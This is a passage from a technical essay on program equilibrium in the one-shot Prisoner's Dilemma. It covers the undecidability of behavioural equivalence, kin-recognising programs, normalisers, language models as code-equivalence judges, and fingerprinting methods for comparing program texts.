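Oesterheld thinks agreeing on a text is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and when the programs do more than play one Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot compares the entire text, so two companies' programs would fail the test if they differed in an unrelated feature, even if the companies had agreed on every line that concerns the game.

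## Why no program can test for identical behaviour in general

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one extra space. An obvious fix is to compare behaviour instead of text. Nakayama calls behaviourally equivalent programs *fellows*, and considers a player, F, that cooperates with all its fellows and defects against all other programs.

F cannot exist, but it would be an excellent program to submit if it did. F is a fellow of itself, so it would cooperate when it read its own text. Any fellow gives the same output as F on every input, so the fellow would also cooperate when it read F's text. F would therefore never cooperate with a program that defects against it, and differences in comments and variable names would no longer matter.

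### Rice's theorem

Call a property of programs *behavioural* if it depends only on the function a program computes, so that whenever one program has the property, all its fellows have it too. Cooperating with DefectBot is a behavioural property, and being under 100 characters long is not. Henry Gordon Rice published this theorem in 1953:

If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

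Suppose a program F plays C against every program that computes the same function as F, and D against every other program. Computing the same function as F is a behavioural property that F has and DefectBot lacks, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable. But F would decide it by choosing between C and D, so F cannot exist. The theorem therefore rules out even a test that only has to recognise programs that behave the same as one fixed program.

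The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* turns any test for behaviour identical to F's into a test for halting. For any program x, we can write a new program that first runs x on x's own text and, if that run ends, does whatever F does. The new program behaves identically to F if x halts on its own text; otherwise it never makes a move, so its behaviour differs from F's. The test would therefore show whether x halts on its own text, which no program can determine for every x.

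This proof uses programs that run forever, which the rules of a program game usually exclude. Under those rules, F would only have to be right about opponents that always halt, which might be easier.

### A proof for players that always halt

It is still impossible. Take any player A that always halts, and any machine M, which may or may not halt. Build a player B from them:

```
B(y):
    run M for as many steps as y has symbols
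    if M has halted: play the opposite of A(y)
    otherwise: play A(y)
```

B always halts, because it runs M for a limited number of steps and A always halts. If M halts after exactly 5,000 steps, B acts like A against every opponent up to 4,999 symbols long and makes the opposite move against every longer one. If M never halts, B acts like A against every opponent. So B is equivalent to A exactly when M never halts. A program can construct B from any M, so a program that could test for equivalence could also determine whether any given machine halts, which no program can do.

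Such comparisons can be as hard as famous problems in mathematics. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c and an exponent n of at least 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halts if it finds them. Pierre de Fermat asserted in the 1630s that no such numbers exist, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. With this M, B is equivalent to A, but for more than 350 years nobody could have proved that equivalence.

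B is also fast. It adds only about as many steps as the opponent has symbols, so a time limit that grows with the opponent's length doesn't help. Putting a fixed cap on the length of every program makes the test possible because it leaves finitely many cases to check, though usually far too many. Tennenholtz's ban on loops also excludes B, which needs a loop to run M.

For any proposed test T, one can even write down a player on which T fails. By the recursion theorem, the player can use its own text:

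```
Spoiler(y):
    run T on the pair (A, MY PROGRAM) for as many steps as y has symbols
    if T has output "equivalent": play the opposite of A(y)
    otherwise: play A(y)
```

Spoiler always halts, so T should return a verdict on it. If T returns "equivalent", Spoiler plays the opposite of A's move against every sufficiently long opponent. If T returns "different", Spoiler plays the same move as A against every opponent. Either verdict is wrong, so T can avoid a mistake only by never returning a verdict.

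A more modest aim is to cooperate with every CliqueBot, whatever its exact text. Nakayama argues from Rice's theorem that no program can recognise all self-recognising players either. The theorem doesn't quite apply, because being self-recognising is not a behavioural property. A self-sacrificing program computes the same function as a self-recognising one without recognising itself. The conclusion is still correct, because if A is a CliqueBot that checks for the text of B instead of its own, then B is self-recognising exactly when M never halts.

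### Finding a difference is easier than confirming sameness

If two players always halt, a computer can run both on one text after another, starting with the shortest, and compare their moves each time. This search eventually finds a difference if there is one, but it never ends if the players are equivalent.

No procedure can confirm every case of equivalence. Suppose one halted exactly when two players were equivalent. A computer could run it alongside the search for a difference, a few steps of each at a time. One of the two would eventually finish, so the computer could decide equivalence, which no program can do in general. The logician Emil Post stated the general principle in 1944 that a question is decidable if one procedure can confirm every "yes" and another can confirm every "no".

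Logicians compare undecidable questions using the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts them by the number of alternating groups of "for every" and "there is" needed in front of a condition a computer can check. The label starts with Π if the first group is "for every" and with Σ if it is "there is", followed by that number.

- Whether a machine halts is a Σ₁ question: *there is* a number of steps after which it has halted.
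- Whether two players that always halt are equivalent is a Π₁ question: *for every* text, they make the same move. One counterexample settles a Π₁ question in the negative.
- Whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent is a Π₂ question: *for every* text and every number of steps s, *there is* a number of steps t such that, if either program has produced an output within s steps, the other has produced the same output within t steps.

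If programs are not guaranteed to halt, it may be impossible to confirm even that two of them behave differently. If one has played C and the other is still running, the second may yet play C, play D, or run forever. Roşu's *Equality of Streams is a Π⁰₂-Complete Problem* analyses infinite sequences defined by a finite set of equations. These sequences amount to functions on the whole numbers, and deciding whether two of them are equal is as hard as any Π⁰₂ question. No procedure can therefore confirm every case of equality, and none can confirm every case of inequality.

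The promise is therefore valuable, but no program can check in general whether a player keeps it. Nakayama notes that it is undecidable whether a given program always reaches a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and concludes that the game needs an outside umpire that can do what no program can.

### Contracts written as formulas

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, the economists Peters and Szentes (2009) study a version of the program game in which the players' commitments don't have to be computable. They start from agreements that depend on other agreements. Pennsylvania, for example, exempts commuters from its income tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement, and it is not obvious how to define "reciprocal" without circularity. Making each contract depend on the other party's action doesn't work, because it can leave the outcome open, as Rubinstein's "I play C if and only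 if my opponent plays C" does, or make the contracts impossible to fulfil, as when two firms each promise to charge strictly less than the other.

In their model, each contract depends on the text of the other contracts, through their code numbers. A contract is a formula of arithmetic, built from whole numbers, addition, multiplication, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, the formula

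(y = 0 or y = 1) and there is a z such that 2z = x + y

is true for y = 0 when x is even and for y = 1 when x is odd. If x is the code of the other player's contract, 0 stands for C and 1 for D, this contract cooperates with even-numbered contracts. Functions that a formula can describe in this way are called *definable*.

The reciprocal contract uses the same trick as a quine. It is built from a template with a blank: "cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text obtained by putting the number ▢ into the blank of text number ▢". When the template's own code number fills the blank, the text described is the completed contract, so the contract cooperates with its copies and no other contracts.

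Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for games with any number of players, but with moves and punishments that are not randomised. Each contract lists the codes that the other players' contracts should have. If exactly one player's contract has the wrong code, the other players punish that player. If two or more contracts have the wrong code, the remaining players still make their agreed moves. Tennenholtz's shared program instead punishes the first mismatch it finds.

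The same idea can support collusion. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, gives an example of two firms with no costs, each of which can charge a whole-number price from 0 to 10. A customer values one firm's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5. Ordinary competition would keep the price at 2 or less. The firms can sustain a price of 9 by using contracts that cut the price to 0 unless the other firm has submitted the expected contract. Szentes concludes that the law should forbid such contracts.

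### What formulas gain and lose

Every formula is either true or false, so a definable contract always determines what a player may do, even if no computer could compute it. Peters and Szentes therefore don't need to exclude programs that fail to halt, which they consider an arbitrary restriction. Fortnow describes their contracts as equivalent to programs that can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given machine halts, or more powerful oracles that do the same for machines with oracles.

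Formulas can also test for some kinds of equivalence that programs can't. Peters and Szentes list as an advantage that a contract can cooperate with any contract that describes a given function, however it is worded. This works if the other contracts are programs, since whether two programs are equivalent is a Π₂ question, which a formula can express. It cannot work for all definable contracts at once. Suppose a formula T accepted exactly the contracts equivalent to A. One could then write a contract that does the opposite of A if T accepts that contract, and the same as A otherwise. T would be wrong about it, just as a program's test is wrong about Spoiler.

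This limit also protects players from some threats. In the game where player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, player 2 might want a contract that always shows the opposite of whatever player 1's contract shows. But if that contract were definable, player 1 could also define the contract "show the side that player 2's contract shows in response to this contract". No outcome could fulfil both contracts, so player 2's contract cannot be definable.

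The drawback is that a contract may require a move that nobody can identify. Peters and Szentes want players to be able to work out what their contracts require, with courts to enforce them. But neither a player nor a judge has a general method for carrying out "cooperate if the other player's program always halts". The contracts in their folk theorem avoid this problem because they only compare codes, which a computer can do. The uncomputable contracts matter only as possible deviations, and comparing codes detects them as easily as any other deviation.

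Greater freedom in writing contracts doesn't solve every problem, either. As the version that Peters and Szentes (2012) published in *Econometrica* states, players with private information can generally achieve less with contracts than a central mediator could arrange. In one of the 2009 paper's examples, only player 1 knows which of two equally likely games they are playing. These are the payoffs in one of them, with player 1's first, and the other is its mirror image, with both players' moves swapped:

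| | Player 2 plays b₁ | Player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |

A mediator could ask player 1 which game is being played and then direct both players to the outcome that gives 3 each. With contracts, player 2's move can depend on the game only if player 1's contract reveals which game it is. Player 2 could then submit a contract that leaves both moves open, read player 1's contract, and choose afterwards. If player 1 responds by playing a₁ with probability π, player 2 gets 4 − π from b₁ and 5π − 1 from b₂. For any π, the larger of these is at least 19/6 (about 3.17), which is more than 3. Player 2 therefore gains by deviating, so no contracts can sustain the outcome.

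### Proofs about particular pairs

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that two particular programs are equivalent. No individual pair is undecidable, because either a program that always prints "equivalent" or one that always prints "different" gives the right answer for that pair, though it can be difficult to know which.

Computer scientists have developed formal rules for proving that two programs are equivalent. *A language-independent proof system for full program equivalence* (2016) covers programs that may not halt, and counts two as equivalent if, on each input, both run forever or both end with the same result. With a system like this, a player could ask opponents to include a proof of equivalence as a comment in their code. The player could then check the proof mechanically, in a process that always ends, though finding the proof may be hard.

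If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, a player that accepts only programs it can prove equivalent to itself never accepts one that computes a different function. However, it must also reject some programs that behave exactly as it does. If every true equivalence had a proof, a computer could confirm any of them by checking all possible proofs in order of length, but no procedure can confirm every true equivalence. *On the Complexity of Stream Equality* reaches the same conclusion for infinite sequences, where no proof system can prove every true equality or every true inequality. The practical choice is therefore which equivalent programs to accept. Nakayama's kinship-recognising programs, for instance, accept only variants made by adding certain redundant instructions.

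## Weaker matches that can be decided

Nakayama's kinship relation uses a short list of redundant instructions, which have no effect when run. A program's descendants are the program itself and every program made by appending instructions from the list to it, in any order and any number of times. If the list has two instructions, a program has 2ⁿ descendants with n additions. Two programs are *kin* if both descend from the same program.

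### Recognising kin

Kinship is decidable because a program can remove all redundant instructions from the end of each text and compare what remains. Nakayama proves decidability using code numbers. A descendant's number is never smaller than its ancestor's, so a search for a common ancestor of x and y can stop at the smaller of their numbers. Without this limit, the search would never end for programs that aren't kin.

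The recursion theorem does the rest. Let f(e, y) be C if e and y are kin, and D otherwise. This function is computable, so some program e plays C exactly against its own kin. In Python, where the instruction `pass` does nothing, the program could look like this:

```
s = 's = %r\ndef play(opponent):\n    me = s %% s\n    while opponent.endswith("\\npass"):\n        opponent = opponent[:-5]\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
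def play(opponent):
    me = s % s
    while opponent.endswith("\npass"):
        opponent = opponent[:-5]
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

This program is the earlier self-recognising player with an added loop that removes `pass` lines from the end of the opponent's text. If a player adds such a line to the program itself, the new program still rebuilds the original's text instead of its own. That mistake would be harmful for CliqueBot, but it is harmless here because the original and the new program have the same kin.

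Nakayama's proof works for any decidable relation, but the cooperation may be one-sided. For example, a program could cooperate exactly when its opponent's text is longer than its own. If two such programs of different lengths meet, the shorter one cooperates and the longer one defects. Kinship avoids this because it holds in both directions, a relative's relative is also a relative, and only programs that compute the same function are related. Every relative of a kin recogniser therefore recognises the same family, and any two members get 3 each. A player who switches to a program outside the family gets at most 1, so any two members form a program equilibrium.

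Nakayama's later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, allows other ways of producing descendants that compute the same function, under three conditions. A program must be able to decide whether one program descends from another, no descendant may have a smaller code number than its ancestor, and two sets of descendants may overlap only if one contains the other. The last condition makes each family a tree. Without it, programs x and z could both be kin to program y but not to each other.

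### Fellows outside the family

Suppose a player puts the `pass` line at the beginning of the program instead of the end. The resulting program, z, computes the same function as the original program, x, but isn't kin to it, because x only removes `pass` lines from the end. Like the half-renamed CliqueBot, z is therefore self-sacrificing, but it cooperates with a whole family of programs that defect against it.

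Nakayama shows that every kin recogniser has such an exploited twin. The set of its kin is decidable, but the set of all programs that compute the same function isn't, so the larger set must contain programs that aren't kin. There are infinitely many of them, because adding finitely many programs to a decidable set leaves it decidable. A longer list of redundant instructions makes the family larger but always leaves some twins outside it.

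He also warns that no procedure can decide which programs are kin recognisers, so no player can cooperate with every family's recognisers and no other programs. The earlier argument about self-recognising players proves this too.

Nakayama nevertheless calls kin recognition a logically maximal extension of self-recognition. That claim is too strong, because one can always add another instruction to the list.

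### Which programs survive in a population

Nakayama also asks which programs would last in a population where the more successful ones spread. A program is *evolutionarily stable* if it is a best reply to itself and does better against any other best reply than that reply does against itself. These are the payoffs to the program in each row:

| | Against always C | Against always D | Against x | Against z |
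|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always D** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **z** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only x is stable. In a population of x, each member gets 3 and any of the other three programs gets at most 1. x can easily invade a population of z, because it gets 4 against z, while z gets 1 against itself. Since x's kin do as well as x does, Nakayama applies a version of the definition to the whole family and shows that the family is stable as a group. He concludes that cooperation among kin can evolve, while one-sided altruism dies out.

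The table contains only one family. With two unrelated families, each would be stable once it was common, and members of one would defect against members of the other. Stability doesn't explain how a family becomes common, since a single x, like a single CliqueBot, gains nothing among programs that always defect. Nakayama also assumes that players run the programs they show.

### From comments to compilers

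Programmers would want to allow differences other than extra instructions at the end. One way is to use a *normaliser*, a program that always halts and rewrites any text in a standard form. A player can then cooperate if the opponent's standard form matches its own.

A normaliser can make two kinds of mistake. If it gives different forms to two programs that behave alike, their players get 1 each instead of 3. If it gives the same form to a cooperator and a defector, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. One such defector destroys the equilibrium, because an opponent can study the normaliser and submit that program.

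The strictest normalisers only remove comments, so they accept programs that differ in their comments and nothing else. Even this can go wrong. Java converts codes such as `\u000a`, which stands for a line break, before it looks for comments. A defector could therefore contain this line:

```
// agreed version \u000a if (true) return "D";
```

A careless normaliser deletes everything from the two slashes to the end of the line, but Java ends the comment at the line break and runs the rest, so the program defects. In Python, indentation determines which instructions belong to an `if`, so a normaliser that removed spaces at the start of lines could treat programs that behave differently as the same.

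A looser normaliser also replaces variable names, for example with v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance. It must give different variables different names. Suppose an honest player stores C in `a` and D in `b`, and plays `a` against a match, while a defector runs the same code but plays `b`. If the normaliser replaced both names with the same symbol, the two programs would look identical.

Quines cause a further problem, because their templates are quoted strings, which a normaliser usually leaves unchanged. If a programmer renames a variable in the instructions but forgets to rename it in the template, the program keeps its standard form and the players still cooperate. If the programmer correctly changes both, the strings differ and the players defect. This is the reverse of what happens with exact matching. The problem disappears if the rules give each program its own text.

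Comparing syntax trees also removes differences in layout and unnecessary brackets. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together, such as which two values `==` compares. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) converted 420 short Python programs to trees and back to text, and found that two of them duplicated others. A tree comparison that ignored operators would be dangerous, because a defector could change `==` to `!=` in the last line of an honest player's program and still match it.

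Software developers use such comparisons too. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), a language model is told to fill gaps in a program and leave the rest alone. It sometimes changes the rest anyway, so the system first checks that the original code is unchanged.

An optimising compiler can accept still more programs by deleting code that never runs, calculating constants in advance and rewriting loops. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in C where an instruction runs only if two pointers hold the same address. The pointers refer to separate variables, so the compiler can safely delete the instruction. But if a compiler wrongly treated some condition as impossible, a defector could put "play D" under that condition, and the compiler would delete the instruction that reveals the defection.

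The rules could prevent this by having the computer run the standard forms instead of the submitted texts. An error in the normaliser might then change what a player's program does, but the computer would still run the same code for any two programs with the same standard form. This would be exact matching, with the normaliser removing stray differences before the game starts.

### Conditions on behaviour instead of text

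Van der Hoek and colleagues want to replace the requirement that the opponent be identical with one about how it behaves, so they don't compare programs. To make such conditions checkable, they use small decision trees instead of general programs. Each branch leads to a move and has a condition, such as "the other player cooperates". Conditions can refer to any player's past, present or future moves. If a tree splits in two, the second branch applies exactly when the first one's condition is false.

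An outcome consists of one path through each player's tree. It is *coherent* if every condition along these paths is true in that outcome. A computer can test this by *model checking*, a standard technique for determining whether a system, typically with finitely many states, satisfies a logical formula. Here are some examples from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Player 1 cooperates exactly if | Player 2 cooperates exactly if | Coherent outcomes |
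|---|---|---|
| **(always)** | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| **player 2 cooperates** | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| **player 2 cooperates** | player 1 defects | none |
| **player 1 cooperates** | player 2 cooperates | all four |

In the second row, neither player can cooperate with a defector, because that would violate the cooperator's condition. The result is the same if player 2 words the same condition differently, for example as "it is not the case that player 1 doesn't cooperate."

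However, mutual defection is also coherent. Rubinstein saw this difficulty in "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", and model checking doesn't remove it. Van der Hoek and colleagues define coherence without reference to payoffs, so they don't prove that cooperation is an equilibrium. If an added rule selected (C, C) whenever it was coherent, the pair in the second row would be an equilibrium. Player 2 makes the same move as player 1 in every coherent outcome, so player 1 couldn't get more than 3 by switching, and the same holds for player 2.

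Checking whether a given outcome is coherent takes *polynomial* time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No known method solves all such problems quickly. To prove that the decision problem is this hard, van der Hoek and colleagues turn a logical formula into a game. Each true-or-false variable becomes a player who can make either of two moves, and another player has a coherent path only if these moves make the formula true. Counting the coherent outcomes is #P-complete, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

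If the players' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle, there is exactly one coherent outcome. This covers players who respond only to past moves, as in tit-for-tat, where a player copies the opponent's previous move. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without a circle, however, at least one player's move is unconditional. If that player cooperates, the other gains by defecting. Cooperation in equilibrium therefore requires circular dependence, which can lead to several coherent outcomes or none.

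### Equivalence checkers and language models

Some tools can prove that two programs or circuits behave alike. In chip design, a logic equivalence checker compares two versions of a circuit and either proves that they match or gives a counterexample. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that engineers generally use language models alongside these checkers, for example to pick out likely matches, because a statistical prediction does not guarantee a match. For software, Li and colleagues describe Stoke, a tool that searches for faster versions of short pieces of machine code. It discards candidates that fail tests, then formally verifies that the new version is equivalent to the old one.

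A player could also ask a language model whether the opponent's program is equivalent to its own. Li and colleagues tested 17 models this way on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Some pairs differed only in variable names, while others used different algorithms or came from optimising compilers. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Renamed variables were the easiest category, with a best score of 91.5%. The best score for programs in CUDA, a language for graphics processors, was only 62.3%.

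By late 2026, good models no longer had difficulty telling whether a small edit changed a program's behaviour. Saghatchian and colleagues made between one and five changes to each of their short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping "and" with "or", and tested five models on 4,500 pairs. The open model Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.71%, but when two programs behaved differently, it identified the change responsible only 54.44% of the time. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the relevant difference.

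Programs by different people are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on programming contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. It counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the tests, and as different if only one did. OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 80% and 93% on contest solutions in the same language, compared with 97% on an older set of small artificial edits. The model was also more likely to accept a wrong solution as equivalent when the problem was harder.

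Overall accuracy hides which kind of mistake a model makes, and for a player the two kinds have different costs:

| Model and test | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Different pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini, CUDA (Li and colleagues)** | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| **o4-mini, Python contest solutions (Sun and colleagues)** | 80% | 93% |
| **o4-mini, C++ contest solutions (Sun and colleagues)** | 83% | 83% |
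| **Llama-3.1-8B, Python contest solutions (Sun and colleagues)** | 98% | 7% |

Suppose that each player cooperates if a model accepts the opponent's program. Let r be the probability that the model accepts an equivalent program, and a the probability that it accepts a particular defector. If the two players' checks are independent, two honest players each get

3r² + 4r(1 − r) + (1 − r)² = 1 + 2r

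on average, while the defector gets 4a + (1 − a) = 1 + 3a. Honesty therefore pays as long as a is less than two thirds of r. With o4-mini's Python scores, an honest player would get 2.6 and a defector that fooled the model at the average rate would get only 1.21. With Llama-3.1-8B, the defector would get 3.79 and the honest player 2.96.

But an average rate is too optimistic, because an opponent can try many defectors on the model beforehand and submit the one that it accepts most often. Li and colleagues show that a small change can be enough. They took a CUDA pair that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent and made two faulty versions of one program, each by removing a single instruction, from a different place, that makes parallel processes wait for each other. o3-mini judged both versions equivalent to the original. Newer models would probably catch this change, but a better average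 score doesn't rule out other changes that they would miss.

Sun and colleagues also found that o4-mini often gives a different verdict when asked the same question again. Two honest players could therefore reach different conclusions about the same pair of programs, so one cooperates and the other defects.

A safer approach is to have the language model write a proof and an ordinary program check it. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026), models write proofs that two programs are equivalent in Liquid Haskell, an extension of Haskell with a built-in proof checker. If the programs differ, the models look for an input on which their behavior differs. *SkillForge* (2026) uses Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and a verifier checks that it does so. The system first confirms that two programs take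 the same types of input and have equivalent specifications, then that they give the same output on every permitted input.

With a sound proof checker, the language model's mistakes can only make the player reject programs that it should have accepted, but this may happen often. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), only 31.0% of the specifications that passed every test led to a proof of equivalence. Some of the others may not have been equivalent, but a failed proof attempt doesn't show which ones.

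## What checking costs when computation is limited

CliqueBot compares program texts instead of proving equivalence, so its check takes time proportional to their length. For two copies of a billion-bit program (125 megabytes) in one computer's memory, this takes about a billion single-bit comparisons, or fewer on a processor that compares 64 bits at once.

When the programs are on different computers, one computer also has to send its program's text to the other, which can take longer than comparing the texts.

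### Comparing texts at a distance

Suppose two servers each hold one player's n-bit program and must determine whether the programs are the same. *Communication complexity* is the study of how many bits they must exchange. Andrew Yao introduced it in 1979 (Pálvölgyi 2005, *Communication Complexity*). In the obvious method, the first server sends its whole program, and the second compares the two programs and sends back one bit with the result, for a total of n + 1 bits.

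*Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (Nikishkin, 2012) notes that if the answer must always be correct, no method can guarantee to compare the servers' n-bit texts using fewer than n + 1 bits. Suppose the servers exchanged the same messages when both held text x as when both held a different text z. They would then exchange those messages again if one held x and the other z, and would wrongly conclude that the texts matched. So each of the 2ⁿ possible texts needs its own sequence of messages, and at least one more sequence must mean "different". Since n bits allow only 2ⁿ sequences, some comparisons must use more than n bits.

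The servers can send far less if they accept a tiny risk of error. Nikishkin describes a method in which both servers treat their texts as large binary numbers. The first server picks a random prime p, divides its number by p, and sends p and the remainder. The second divides its own number by p and checks whether it gets the same remainder.

Equal texts always give equal remainders, and different texts do so only if p divides the difference between their numbers. For example, 1,000 and 1,021 differ by 21, which is 3 × 7, so their remainders match only if p is 3 or 7. Two n-bit numbers differ by less than 2ⁿ, and each prime factor is at least 2, so the difference has at most n prime factors. If the server chooses p from many more than n primes, it is therefore very unlikely to pick one that divides the difference.

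For a billion-bit program, at most a billion primes can fail. There are 425,656,284,035,217,743 primes below 2⁶⁴, according to Smith's *Number of primes <= 2^(2^n) = pi(A001146(n))*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If the server picks one of these at random, the probability of accepting a different text is at most

10⁹ / (4.26 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 1 in 426 million. The prime and the remainder take 64 bits each, so with the one-bit reply the servers exchange 129 bits instead of a billion and one. The real risk is lower still, since a number of this size can have only about 36 million *different* prime factors. This reduces the bound to about 1 in 12 billion.

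The number of bits grows with the logarithm of n, so doubling the program's length adds only about two bits for the same error bound, one for a larger prime and one for a larger remainder.

If both servers can see the same random bits, the number of bits they need to send doesn't depend on the length of the program. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes Yao's method from 1979. The servers read a shared random string as long as the programs. Each server counts the positions where both its text and the random string have a 1. The first server then sends one bit for whether its count is odd or even, and the second compares it with its own. If the texts differ at some position, changing the random bit there changes the parity of exactly one of the two counts, so the parities differ for exactly half of all random strings. Yao's method repeats this with a second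 random string, which reduces the chance of missing a difference from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4.

| Method, for a billion-bit program | Bits exchanged, including the reply | Chance of accepting a different text |
|---|---|---|
| **Send the whole text** | 1,000,000,001 | 0 |
| **Random prime below 2⁶⁴** | 129 | at most 1 in 426 million |
| **Two shared random strings** | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| **29 shared random strings** | 30 | about 1 in 537 million |

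All these methods can mistake a different program for a copy, but they never reject a copy. By the same calculation as for language models that judge equivalence, a player gains nothing by submitting a different text if it passes less than two thirds of the time. Two CliqueBots would therefore be an equilibrium even if they checked only a single parity bit, with an error of 1/2. However, any DefectBot they met would exploit them half the time, getting a payoff of 4.

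Sending a short fingerprint reduces communication, but the servers still have to read both texts in full. The check also relies on each server to report the program it will actually run, since a defector could send the fingerprint of CliqueBot's text instead.

### Why the prime must come last

The error bound assumes that the prime is chosen at random after the players have fixed their programs. An opponent who knows p in advance can always defeat the test. They write a defecting program that ends with a 64-bit comment, chosen so that the whole text has the same remainder as CliqueBot's. Finding that comment takes a single division.

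*Sketching in Adversarial Environments* (Mironov, Naor and Segev, 2011) discusses this problem for large data sets. Methods that use shared randomness usually assume that the random string is independent of the data, but an adversary who sees the string first can choose data that makes the method fail. One example in the paper is a plagiarism check in which the suspect wrote one of the documents being compared.

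The servers can avoid the problem by drawing the prime after both players have submitted their programs, but they must communicate at that point. If each server can instead send only one message to a referee, and the servers share no randomness, the messages must be much longer. Mironov and colleagues cite a proof that the product of the two message lengths must be at least proportional to the program's length, n. With messages of equal length, each server would need to send tens of thousands of bits for a billion-bit program.

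They also describe a method that comes close to this limit. Each server encodes its text so that any two different texts give codes that differ in most places, and arranges the code in a square. One server sends a random row and the other a random column. The referee compares the two bits where the row and column cross.

Sometimes a player has to publish a fingerprint before the opponent writes a program, so nobody can draw the prime afterwards. A *cryptographic hash function*, which is designed for such cases, is a fixed, public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string. Its designers aim to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same result. Such pairs must exist, because there are more texts than short strings, so a hash relies on the assumption that nobody can find one, whereas the random prime has a proven error bound against any opponent.

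SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. If trial and error is the best available method, an opponent needs about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match the hash of a given CliqueBot. The player who proposes the shared text has an easier task, because they can vary both an honest program and a defecting one until two hashes match. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would still take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

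If CliqueBot receives only the hash of the opponent's text, it needs its own hash for comparison. It can't simply contain that hash, because inserting the hash changes the text and therefore the hash. Some value might happen to be the hash of the text that contains it, but finding one by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The program can instead rebuild its text as a quine and hash the result:

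```
s = 's = %r\nfrom hashlib import sha256\ndef play(opponent_hash):\n    me = s %% s\n    return "C" if opponent_hash == sha256(me.encode()).hexdigest() else "D"'
from hashlib import sha256
def play(opponent_hash):
    me = s % s
    return "C" if opponent_hash == sha256(me.encode()).hexdigest() else "D"
```

A program can easily contain the hash of another program that is already finished. Two programs can't each contain the other's hash this way, because each would have to be finished before the other. Instead, each can rebuild both programs' texts by Smullyan's method for pairs of programs and then compute the hash it needs.

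### Comparing behaviour on limited inputs

Behavioural equivalence becomes decidable when every input has at most n bits and every program halts within T steps. Checking it requires trying about 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs, which takes work proportional to 2ⁿ × T.

In a program game, the input is the opponent's text, so n is the length of the longest permitted program. The short program from the first section, which cooperates with texts of under 100 characters, is itself 66 characters (528 bits) long. Testing a program on every input up to that length would take more than 10¹⁵⁸ runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

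A cleverer method might avoid trying every input, but probably not in all cases. A computer can convert any program with these limits into a *circuit*, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, whose size is at most polynomial in n and T. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is coNP-complete (Jordan, 2013, *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*), so deciding whether they differ is NP-complete. An input on which they differ is easy to check but may be hard to find.

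The proof of hardness also works for players. Given a fast player A and a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, we can build a player B that plays the opposite of A if the first n bits of the opponent's text make the formula true, and the same move as A otherwise. B plays differently from A against some opponent exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether the two players ever differ therefore means deciding whether such a choice exists, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

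Jordan points out two consequences. First, no polynomial-time normaliser can give two circuits the same standard form exactly when they compute the same function, unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Second, a few simple rules, such as replacing "not (a and b)" with "not a or not b", are enough to turn any logical expression into any equivalent one, but for some equivalent pairs the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of their length, unless NP = coNP. So even if an opponent offers such a derivation as proof of equivalence, it may be too long to read.

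Checking whether two programs are equivalent can be hard even when neither contains loops. Ibarra and Leininger (1982), in *The Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Simple Loop-Free Programs*, studied programs that add, subtract, and compare whole numbers, multiply or divide them by constants, and skip forward. They show that equivalence can be decided in time exponential in the square of the programs' combined length, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs, but not in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem remains hard when programs have only two variables and can only double a variable, halve it, or add one variable to the other.

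These results concern the hardest cases, so the equivalence checkers used in chip design can still succeed on the circuits engineers write. But an opponent in a program game can deliberately choose a hard case.

### Programs that are easier to compare

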